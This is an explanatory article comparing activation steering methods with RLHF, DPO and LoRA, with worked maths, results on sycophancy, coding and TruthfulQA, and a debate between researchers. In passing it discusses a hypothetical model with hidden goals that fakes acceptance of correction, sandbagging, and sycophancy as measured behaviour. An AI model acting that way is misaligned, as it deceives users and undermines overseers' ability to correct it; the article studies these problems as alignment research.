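# Activation steering and reinforcement learning from feedback as ways to align language models

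## How steering and feedback training change a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece across an enormous body of writing. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Alignment, in this sense, means getting a model to behave as the people who build and use it intend.

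Apart from writing a better prompt, developers have two main ways to align a language model. The first is to train it further on feedback about its answers, which changes its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form of this training, and in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT. The second is activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. Steering can require very little computation, and a developer can strengthen it, turn it off or reverse it for each request. Researchers disagree about whether it could replace feedback training.

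### From text to the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector's length is the same throughout the model, at 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL (an early OpenAI model) and 12,288 in GPT-3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses them to compute an update for every token position and adds it to the vector there. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

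A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun it refers to. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, write the whole layer in two lines:

$$Y = X + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(X)), \qquad Z = Y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Y))$$

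Here X is the layer's input, Z is its output, MHA is multi-head attention, and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it. This makes steering possible, because a vector added at layer 13 carries on to layer 14 and beyond, along with whatever the later layers compute in response to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. If only three tokens existed, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. If the middle logit rose by 1,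 the probabilities would become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06.

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a complete response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the literature calls the language model itself a policy.

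### Steering and three ways to find a vector

Steering changes the activation h at a chosen layer by adding a vector v to it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the operation in this form. The number α sets the steering strength. Setting it to zero gives the original model, and a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Everything above the chosen layer computes with the shifted activation. The user also has to choose the layer and the token positions at which to add the vector, usually by trying several. Finding a v that corresponds to something like honesty or refusing a dangerous request is harder.

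One solution is to compare the model's activations on contrasting texts. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) does this with only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Its method, activation addition, pads the two prompts to equal length, runs the model on each, records the activations entering a chosen layer, and subtracts one set from the other. When the model processes a user's prompt, the method multiplies this difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at that layer. The remaining layers then run as usual. The method requires no training, only two runs of the model and a search for a good layer and strength.

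A single pair is a noisy guide, though, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (The conference version lists the same first author as Rimsky, and many later papers cite the method under that name.) Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different endings. A question in their set for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A consents and answer B declines. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the answer that does not. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the activation at that letter in both prompts and averages the differences:

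$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\right]$$

D is the set of questions, p is a question, c_p and c_n are the letters of the two answers, and a_L is the activation at layer L. The prompts in a pair are identical up to their last token, so subtracting their activations cancels out the question's contribution. The letters also affect the result, because activations on "A" always differ from activations on "B". This effect averages out only if each letter stands for the target behaviour about equally often.

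Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at run time, at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative multiplier. They keep the multiplier small because large ones degrade the text. Computing a vector takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that CAA gets its vector from activations at the letter "A", which the model computes while reading an answer someone else has supplied. The model may go on to write something quite different. In their example, they took a question about a secret deposit of gold, appended the option of keeping the gold quietly, applied the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, and let the chat model Llama 2 continue. It wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone.

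So they define a good vector by its effect on the probability of whole responses. Their data are triples: a question q, a complete response r_T that shows the target behaviour, and a complete response r_O that shows its opposite. The method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), looks for the v that minimises this loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{d,\,(q,r_T,r_O)}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_T\mid A_L(q)+dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_T\mid A_L(q))} - d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_O\mid A_L(q)+dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_O\mid A_L(q))}\right)\right]$$

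A_L(q) stands for the activations at layer L, and π_{L+1} for the part of the model above that layer. Each fraction divides the probability of a response with the vector by its probability without it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the steered model departs from the original. For each batch of data, d is set at random to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The loss falls when adding v (d = +1) makes the target response more likely relative to its opposite, or when subtracting v (d = −1) makes it less likely, so the same vector is trained to work in both directions.

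Gradient descent minimises the loss. The vector v starts at zero, and each step computes how the loss would change with each entry of v, then moves v slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The model's weights stay fixed. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same kind of loss but learns the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a much longer vector in which few entries are active at once. The hope is that each entry corresponds to a single concept.

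Preference pairs still require somebody to supply a better and a worse answer. With a reward, a function r(x, y) that scores any response, nobody has to write or choose the answers at all. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) took this route in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They put one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. For each mathematics problem the steered model writes several solutions, and a solution earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. Drawing tokens at random is not something one can differentiate, so the update uses a standard workaround, the policy gradient:

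$$\nabla_v J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_v \log \pi_v(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

J is the expected reward, and b(x) is the average reward of the solutions sampled for that problem. The gradient on the right is the direction to move v to make solution y more likely. The update moves v in that direction if y's reward is above average, and in the opposite direction if it is below. If every sampled solution is wrong, they all have the average reward and do not move v. The procedure is gradient ascent on reward, and it takes far more computation than CAA. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues generate 16 solutions for each of 128 problems, or 2,048 in total, for a single step.

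### RLHF step by step

RLHF applies the same gradient to the model's weights, with a reward that comes from human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the recipe that later work treats as standard, for a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model.

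Next, the model produces several responses to a given prompt, and a labeller ranks them by preference. A ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Much of the method's appeal is that people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent answer or score one out of ten.

Pairs of this kind are not yet a reward. To get one, RLHF borrows a statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

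$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

If two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that people pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. The assumption is a convenient approximation. It gives each response to a prompt one score for everybody, so it cannot represent two groups of people who want opposite things.

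The reward model that learns these scores is usually a language model with one small addition, a linear layer that reads the final activation at the last token and outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where φ stands for the reward model's weights. With the preferred response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. With the order wrong by one point, it is 1.31, and the correction is correspondingly larger. For InstructGPT this stage drew on 33,000 prompts.

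During reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets a score from the reward model. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this on another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them.

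Pursuing the score alone would be risky, because the reward model has seen only the kind of text that appeared in its comparisons. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

θ stands for the policy's weights. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of log(π_θ / π_ref), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the policy gives a response four times the probability that the reference model gave it. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.139 from its reward. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one leaves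 it freer to chase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Other kinds of feedback

Later methods replace different parts of this pipeline. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the labellers and picks the better response according to guidelines written by people; the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. It checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, and sets the reward accordingly. Sinii and colleagues trained their steering vectors with a reward of this type. Lambert notes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards switch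 off the KL penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes furthest in cutting things out. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the KL-regularised objective has a known best solution. One can turn that solution around and express the reward through the policy, as β log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

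$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The score s_θ is positive for a response that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for one that it makes less likely. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no responses during training. Training raises the score of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections on pairs where the rejected response outscores the preferred one by the most. Cao and colleagues based their loss for steering vectors, given above, on DPO. When d is +1, their loss is the DPO loss with the unsteered model as the reference model and v trained instead of θ.

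A drawback of DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas RLHF keeps scoring the policy's current outputs, including new kinds of mistake. But DPO is much easier to run, which is partly why many experiments comparing steering with "preference training" use DPO or plain supervised fine-tuning instead of RLHF. Their results are weaker evidence about how steering compares with full reinforcement learning.

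Developers today usually combine several of these methods, and RLHF in the narrow sense has become one stage of a longer process. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, starts with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then trains on about a million preference pairs, and ends with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. Some recipes from 2026 first train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then teach a single model to imitate them all.

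### Small changes to the weights

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use a cheaper substitute called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix W₀ and learn a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

In GPT-3, a square matrix W₀ with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, A has four rows and B has four columns, so together they hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the original model. If the correction BA is added to W₀ after training, the finished model runs no slower than the original. LoRA is only a way of storing a change, and the change itself can be trained with demonstrations, DPO or a reward.

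LoRA and steering both leave the original weights alone and train few parameters, but they can express different changes. LoRA's correction BAx depends on the input x, so it can be large for one token and close to zero for the next. A steering vector adds the same v whatever the text. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiments around this difference. It compares a fixed vector per layer with LoRA, with training all the weights, and with an intermediate method, a vector whose strength the model recomputes at each token from the current activation.

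### Where a change acts and where it comes from

People often present steering and reinforcement learning as opposites: a quick adjustment from a few examples on one side, a long optimisation against a reward on the other. That runs two choices together. One is where the intervention acts, on activations or on weights. The other is where its direction comes from, which can be a contrast between examples, a set of labelled preferences or a reward. Either can vary while the other stays fixed:

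| Source of the direction | Acts on activations | Acts on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples | Activation addition, CAA | Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples |
| Labelled preferences | BiPO, YaPO | DPO |
| A reward | Steering vectors trained by policy gradient | RLHF, verifiable rewards |

The table's rows are a simplification. RLHF's reward is itself a summary of labelled preferences, and the table leaves out some sources of direction. Cai and colleagues, for instance, mostly obtain their vectors by training a steered model to imitate one that has already been through reinforcement learning. The columns also overlap. Turner and colleagues observe that steering vectors act like "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network stores among its parameters and adds to its activations. If a developer adds the same vector at the same strength at every position for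 every user, it makes little difference whether one calls the result a steered model or a model with one more bias. With steering, though, the developer can still change α or drop the vector at any moment. Some researchers deliberately combine the columns. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) injects vectors during training so that they shape the weight updates.

The grid is a useful check on what an experiment can establish. CAA and RLHF differ in both row and column, so if RLHF does better, the reason might be that weights can express more than a vector can, or that a reward carries more information than a few hundred multiple-choice questions. The result alone is not enough to tell which. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a fixed reward and varied only what was trained: one steering vector per layer, LoRA matrices, or every weight in the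 model.

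## The view that steering can replace reward training

If a vector from a few dozen examples could make a model honest, developers could skip most of the RLHF pipeline, including the labellers and the reward model. Steering researchers have mostly claimed less than this. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, says its method takes "far less compute and implementation effort" than fine-tuning or RLHF, but concludes that it complements existing methods. *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) goes further and proposes steering as an alternative to standard preference training, reporting better results than DPO in its tests.

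Some people also favour steering because it doesn't optimise the model against whoever judges its answers, but the arguments in these works are based on cost and on how much each method can gain from the same data.

### Cheaper and easier to change

Turner and colleagues' method needs only forward passes, the same computation that runs when anyone uses the model. Training also needs backward passes, which compute how each weight should change and require far more hardware. The method needs no labelled data, and Turner and colleagues found most of their example prompt pairs within minutes.

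Proponents of this view also stress that steering lets users adjust a model's behavior while it runs. They borrow a distinction between "ballistic" steering, which aims the model once, during training, and "online" steering, which can redirect it repeatedly during use. Fine-tuning is ballistic. It can also invalidate earlier findings about how a model works, because one gradient update may change every weight. A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so findings about them still hold.

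Their boldest hypothesis is that steering might control things that fine-tuning cannot. They suggest that the weights store skills and a mixture of possible goals, while the goal that is active at a given moment depends on context, and therefore on short-lived activations. They also speculate that later methods might find something like a general "be helpful" vector.

The experiments behind these claims were modest. Turner and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one test, they added a vector for weddings while the model continued the phrase "I went up to my friend and said". At the best layer, more than 90% of 200 continuations contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector. The vector made almost no difference to the model's answers on a large set of factual questions. But they compared the steered model only with the unsteered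 one, not with a model trained with RLHF, and making a model mention weddings is a much smaller task than making it helpful and safe. The results support the claim that steering takes little compute, but they don't show whether it can replace RLHF.

### What training leaves in the data

In *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, a blog post about their CAA paper, Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) argued that steering is a different operation from training, and that it can extract information from a dataset after the model has stopped learning from it through training. Turner, a co-author, wrote the text. If steering were only a weaker form of training, the fact that it needs few resources would not be enough reason to use it instead.

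His example is a multiple-choice question that asks the model to give up its core goal for a new one. Answer A accepts the change and answer B objects. Supervised fine-tuning towards A minimises −log p(A), where p(A) is the probability of that answer. If A and B are the only possible answers, p(A) depends only on the gap between their logits, z_A − z_B, and the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial\,[-\log p(A)]}{\partial (z_A - z_B)} = -\,(1 - p(A))$$

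When the model is undecided, at p(A) = 0.5, the example widens the gap with a gradient of 0.5. At p(A) = 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, so the example has almost no further effect on the model.

CAA subtracts the activations at one answer letter from those at the other, regardless of how likely the model was to choose either. The difference is zero only if the two sets of activations are identical, so CAA can still produce a vector from a model that would always answer A.

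In the comments, Turner compared this to a hungry person who has learned to turn towards the donut shop at a certain crossroads. Once they always turn that way, rewarding the choice teaches them nothing more. But they are still more in the mood for donuts near the shop than near the train station, and if that difference in mood could be added elsewhere, they would want donuts wherever they were. Turner said he did not know whether language models work like this.

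One commenter applied the argument to a harder case, a model with hidden goals that always picks A because it is pretending to accept correction. More training on A would only reinforce the pretence, while contrasting A with B might reveal what the model computes when it refuses. The commenter then asked why one shouldn't just write B into the prompt and let the model continue. Turner answered that he did not see why this would reveal the same thing. The question is fair, since CAA gets its activations from such a prompt, but the vector also makes it possible to carry that internal state over to other prompts.

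The argument is sound, but it shows only that some difference between the activations remains. Only experiments can show whether adding that difference improves behaviour. The argument also concerns training on a fixed set of answers. RLHF keeps generating and scoring new responses, so it still has a training signal after the model has learned to answer one question.

### The sycophancy experiment

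The experiment by Turner and his co-authors grew out of a disagreement. In *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, a 2023 post, Nina Panickssery steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards and away from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. Meta had already trained the model with RLHF, and Turner commented that her steering vector seemed to have improved on that training. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that Meta had probably not bothered to train against obvious sycophancy, and that the problem would go away if it did. Turner predicted that a vector would still help after such training.

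The team gave both methods the same multiple-choice pairs. For steering, they computed a CAA vector and added or subtracted it at layer 15. For fine-tuning, they trained the model to choose the letter of either the sycophantic answer or the other one, updating only the weights of layer 15. Fine-tuning could therefore have learned the steering vector by changing a bias term in that layer, but it was unclear whether gradient descent would find it.

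Fine-tuning did what it was meant to do on multiple-choice questions: the trained models gave the intended letter on about 95% of new ones. The team then asked for free-form answers to questions such as whether it is a good idea to pretend to like a friend's dress. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer put being agreeable ahead of being truthful. These are the shares of answers it rated sycophantic:

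| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned against sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

Adding the vector raised sycophancy by 14 percentage points, and fine-tuning on the same data raised it by 4.5. Together they raised it by 24.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Turner reasoned that if both methods had been doing the same thing, the vector would have had much less effect after fine-tuning. He warned that this was a single data point, and said he generally expected the combined effect to be slightly less than the sum.

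The result is good evidence that the two methods generalised differently. Training on letters taught the model a lot about letters but little about prose, while a vector from the same letters carried over to prose. The result is weaker evidence for the argument about leftover signal. A team member confirmed in the comments that all the vectors came from the original model, even those used on the fine-tuned versions. So the team did not check whether a model that has learned all it can from the data still yields a useful vector.

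### Replies from the critics

The large effects in the table are all increases in sycophancy, but a developer would want to reduce it, and the methods did that about equally well. Fine-tuning reduced the rate from 8% to 2%, the vector reduced it to 1%, and using both reduced it to 2%. A commenter concluded that Greenblatt had been right, since training had nearly eliminated the problem and steering had added nothing measurable. Turner replied that an added benefit could not show up when both methods were already close to zero, and offered to repeat the test on harder questions. Both points are fair. The free-form questions were easy for this model. On the multiple-choice questions the team used in a separate test, the same model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 80%.

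Subtracting the vector also worsened performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 63% to 58%, according to the version of the post on Alex Turner's website. The post gives no MMLU score for the fine-tuned models, so readers cannot tell which method reduced sycophancy with less harm to MMLU performance.

Greenblatt had a more basic objection. In the thread where the dispute began, he called the set-up an unnatural way to fine-tune, and he expected fine-tuning to do better under more natural conditions. Somebody who wants a model to write less flattering prose would train it on prose, or run DPO on pairs of written answers, rather than train it to pick letters and hope that this generalizes. This seems to me the strongest reply to the replacement claim, because the experiment's main finding is that training on letters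 generalizes poorly.

Another commenter suspected that the weighting of the examples explained part of the gap. CAA counts every pair equally, but the slope above shows that fine-tuning gives a weight of 0.2 to an example whose answer already has a probability of 0.8, and a weight of 0.8 to one whose answer has a probability of 0.2. The commenter suggested evening this out, and thought that fine-tuning might then capture some or most of CAA's advantage. The commenter proposed, with little confidence, giving the less likely answer four times the weight, but by the slope, the likelier answer needs the extra weight. The post does not report a test of this idea.

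The team had also compared CAA with few-shot prompting, which places example answers before the question. The critics thought the prompts were weak. On the 13-billion-parameter model, examples of non-sycophantic answers appeared to make sycophancy worse, so one commenter suspected something was wrong with the examples. Telling the model not to be sycophantic would have been a fairer comparison. One of the experimenters agreed with the criticism and added that every condition had included an instruction to be honest, which made the comparison less clear. Even with these prompts, Panickssery and colleagues found few-shot examples better than CAA at increasing sycophancy, though worse at reducing it.

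Turner has since become less confident. In the original post, he hoped that steering would work as well on the largest models and become a standard part of alignment. After a later trial on Google's Gemini models, he added "I was wrong!" below that passage on his website. CAA is still used as a baseline for newer steering methods, as in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

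### PaLRS, a training-free alternative to DPO

La Cava and Tagarelli directly compared steering with preference training. Their method, PaLRS, uses the same kind of preference pairs as DPO. They drew 100 examples at random from a public set of mathematics preferences and another 100 from a set about coding, and made a separate vector from each group of 100.

PaLRS runs the model on the answers alone, without the questions, so that the vector reflects what separates good answers from bad ones. It records activations at the formatting tokens that follow the text, in layers between 30% and 90% of the way up the model. For each token position i and layer ℓ, it averages the activations for the chosen answers, does the same for the rejected ones, and subtracts:

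$$r_{i,\ell} = \mu^{(+)}_{i,\ell} - \mu^{(-)}_{i,\ell}$$

This is close to CAA but uses whole answers instead of letters. It produces one candidate vector for every combination of position and layer. PaLRS takes the dot product of each candidate with the average activation for chosen answers at the same layer, and keeps the candidate whose dot product has the largest absolute value. It then rescales that vector to the length of the average activation, multiplies it by α, and adds it at every token position in that layer.

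Because of the rescaling, α = 1 means adding a vector as long as the average activation. All five models that La Cava and Tagarelli tried got worse at that strength. Some still benefited at 0.8, while Mistral and the smallest Llama model began to get worse between 0.4 and 0.6. The method therefore needs no training but does require a search, which La Cava and Tagarelli used to choose both the strength and the subset of data.

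They measured the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The scores are the fraction correct:

| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, maths vector | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
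| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Every model improved on the task its vector targeted. Average scores on five general tests mostly changed by no more than about 1%, but Llama 3B's fell 3.2% with the maths vector, which also lowered its coding score from 0.60 to 0.56.

La Cava and Tagarelli compared PaLRS with DPO by training each model on the same 100 pairs. PaLRS scored higher every time. Relative to the DPO score, it was between 2.6% (OLMo) and 20.5% (Mistral) higher on GSM8K, and between 2.6% and 23.1% higher on HumanEval. It was also about ten times faster, taking 31 seconds on Llama 3B compared with 300 seconds for DPO.

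These margins are weaker evidence about DPO than they seem, because in some cases DPO had hardly changed the model. The margins work out to a GSM8K score of about 0.44 for Mistral after DPO, compared with 0.45 before. OLMo stayed at 0.75, and Llama 8B stayed at 0.78 on HumanEval. In these cases PaLRS was in effect competing with no intervention. DPO's small effect is unsurprising with 100 pairs, since La Cava and Tagarelli describe thousands as normal for preference training. Their result is useful to somebody who has only 100 pairs, but a developer with far more data would need to know how the two methods compare as the dataset grows, and the experiment covers only one size.

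The scores also come from the best configurations the search found, tested on small curated samples of the benchmarks. A gain of 0.02, like Llama 8B's on coding, amounts to very few questions. If the search used the same questions as the final test, some of the improvement may come from picking configurations that scored well by chance.

La Cava and Tagarelli did not compare steering with RLHF, and most of their models had already been trained with RLHF or something similar. The three Llama models had received supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and OLMo supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Only Mistral had received supervised fine-tuning alone. The gains therefore show what steering can add to models that, in most cases, had already been aligned by training. Testing whether steering can replace RLHF would require taking a model without preference or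 reward training, steering one copy, training another with RLHF, and comparing the two.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. In mathematics and coding, the preferred answer is usually the correct one, and a program can check it. Much of what developers want from alignment is less clear-cut, such as refusing a dangerous request while still answering a harmless one that resembles it. La Cava and Tagarelli did not test whether a single vector can make a model do that.

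## The view that reward training remains the stronger default

The clearest case for keeping RLHF as the default is still Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Turner on the forum LessWrong. Turner had written that steering vectors made models more truthful and less sycophantic, and that these gains added to those from prompting and fine-tuning. Greenblatt, who had already doubted the sycophancy result, asked what steering would improve that good reward training would not.

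### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt called well-optimised online RLHF "a very strong baseline" for average performance as judged by human labellers. By "online" he meant that developers keep collecting new judgements and training on them as the model's inputs and outputs change. This process directly optimises what the labellers score, so if the model sometimes produces a better kind of answer, training will make it more common.

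On this view, a rival method can outperform reward training only where exploration fails or the labels are bad. Exploration fails when the model never writes a good response during training, because training cannot reinforce a response that never earns a reward. If a good response has a probability of one in a million and training samples 100,000 responses, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears. Greenblatt's most worrying example of this problem was sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides what it can do, though he thought developers could avoid this with current models. Bad labels are a problem because if people reward the wrong answers, the model learns their mistakes.

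Greenblatt saw two ways for a new training method to help. It could learn more from each example, so that developers could spend their labelling budget on fewer, more careful judgements. It could also generalise better, so that people could label easy cases and rely on the model to apply what it learned to hard ones. He asked Turner which of these he was predicting, and admitted that the two are hard to separate in practice.

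His prediction that training would remove obvious sycophancy rested on the same reasoning. Ordinary people can recognise flattery, so labellers could catch it if developers told them to watch for it. He would count human feedback as failing only if labellers missed the bad behaviour even with help from AI, and no obvious remedy fixed that.

The list needs only a small change to explain how to beat RLHF on average score. "Bad labels" has to include a bad reward, because a reward model can score new kinds of text wrongly even if every label it was trained on was right. Another commenter in the thread had thought the whole point of steering was to avoid the failures that come from optimising against human feedback.

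The list omits some reasons for wanting steering because it takes average performance as the goal. A model that behaves terribly in one conversation in a million still has an excellent average, and sampling more responses won't reveal the problem if nobody gives the model the input that triggers it. A developer may also need to block a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) before a training run could finish. Greenblatt allowed for something close to this when he noted that Turner might doubt that anyone would run well-optimised RLHF. One commenter valued steering because it makes a small, known change, like flipping a flag in a program, whereas training may build new circuits that nobody understands. That advantage would not appear in any score, and the commenter conceded that it depends on finding vectors that each represent a single concept.

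In an earlier note, Greenblatt accepted that steering sometimes needs fewer examples than LoRA fine-tuning. He described a case where this could matter for safety, in which a company catches its model doing something egregious, has only a handful of examples, and has to fix the model before putting it back into use. He expected much less from steering when data is plentiful. He would be "pretty surprised" if steering could raise a metric any further after developers had fine-tuned on many good demonstrations and then run reinforcement learning against that metric. He offered no experiment to support this forecast.

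### The Gemini trial

At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja (2025) tried steering on Gemini 1.5, which was then Google's main model family. They hoped steering would add to the gains from fine-tuning and prompting, need less data, and let the company respond quickly to new problems. CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early results on 1.5 were poor, so they switched to the preference-trained vectors of Cao and colleagues.

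Their main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch models repeating common misconceptions. They used the multiple-choice version and trained the vector on 256 questions to widen the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. For comparison, they put all 256 questions in the prompt as worked examples, and separately used them to train a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible. On a 50-layer model, a LoRA of a commonly used rank has about 12,800 times as many parameters as a steering vector.

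Google then released a moderate upgrade, which Turner and Kurzeja call 1.5v2, and they ran the comparison again. These are the shares of questions answered correctly, with some of the figures for the older model worked out from the reported gains:

| Method | Gemini 1.5v1 Flash | Gemini 1.5v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
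| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA plus vector | 93.3% | no better than LoRA |

The vector worked about as well on the new version of Flash, the smaller and faster Gemini model, as on the old one, adding 17.6 percentage points instead of 16. Examples in the prompt helped far more than before, adding 20 points instead of 4. The new version had become much better at following instructions and learning from examples in its prompt, but it had not simply learned the answers, since it scored no higher than the old one without help. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the old version had been unusually bad at these skills, which had made steering look good.

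The trial's results also bear on both of the advantages Greenblatt had asked about. A vector trained for one step on a single question had raised the old model's TruthfulQA score by more than 10 points, which suggested that steering needed very little data. On the new model, training on one question no longer produced a significant gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from only 16 questions.

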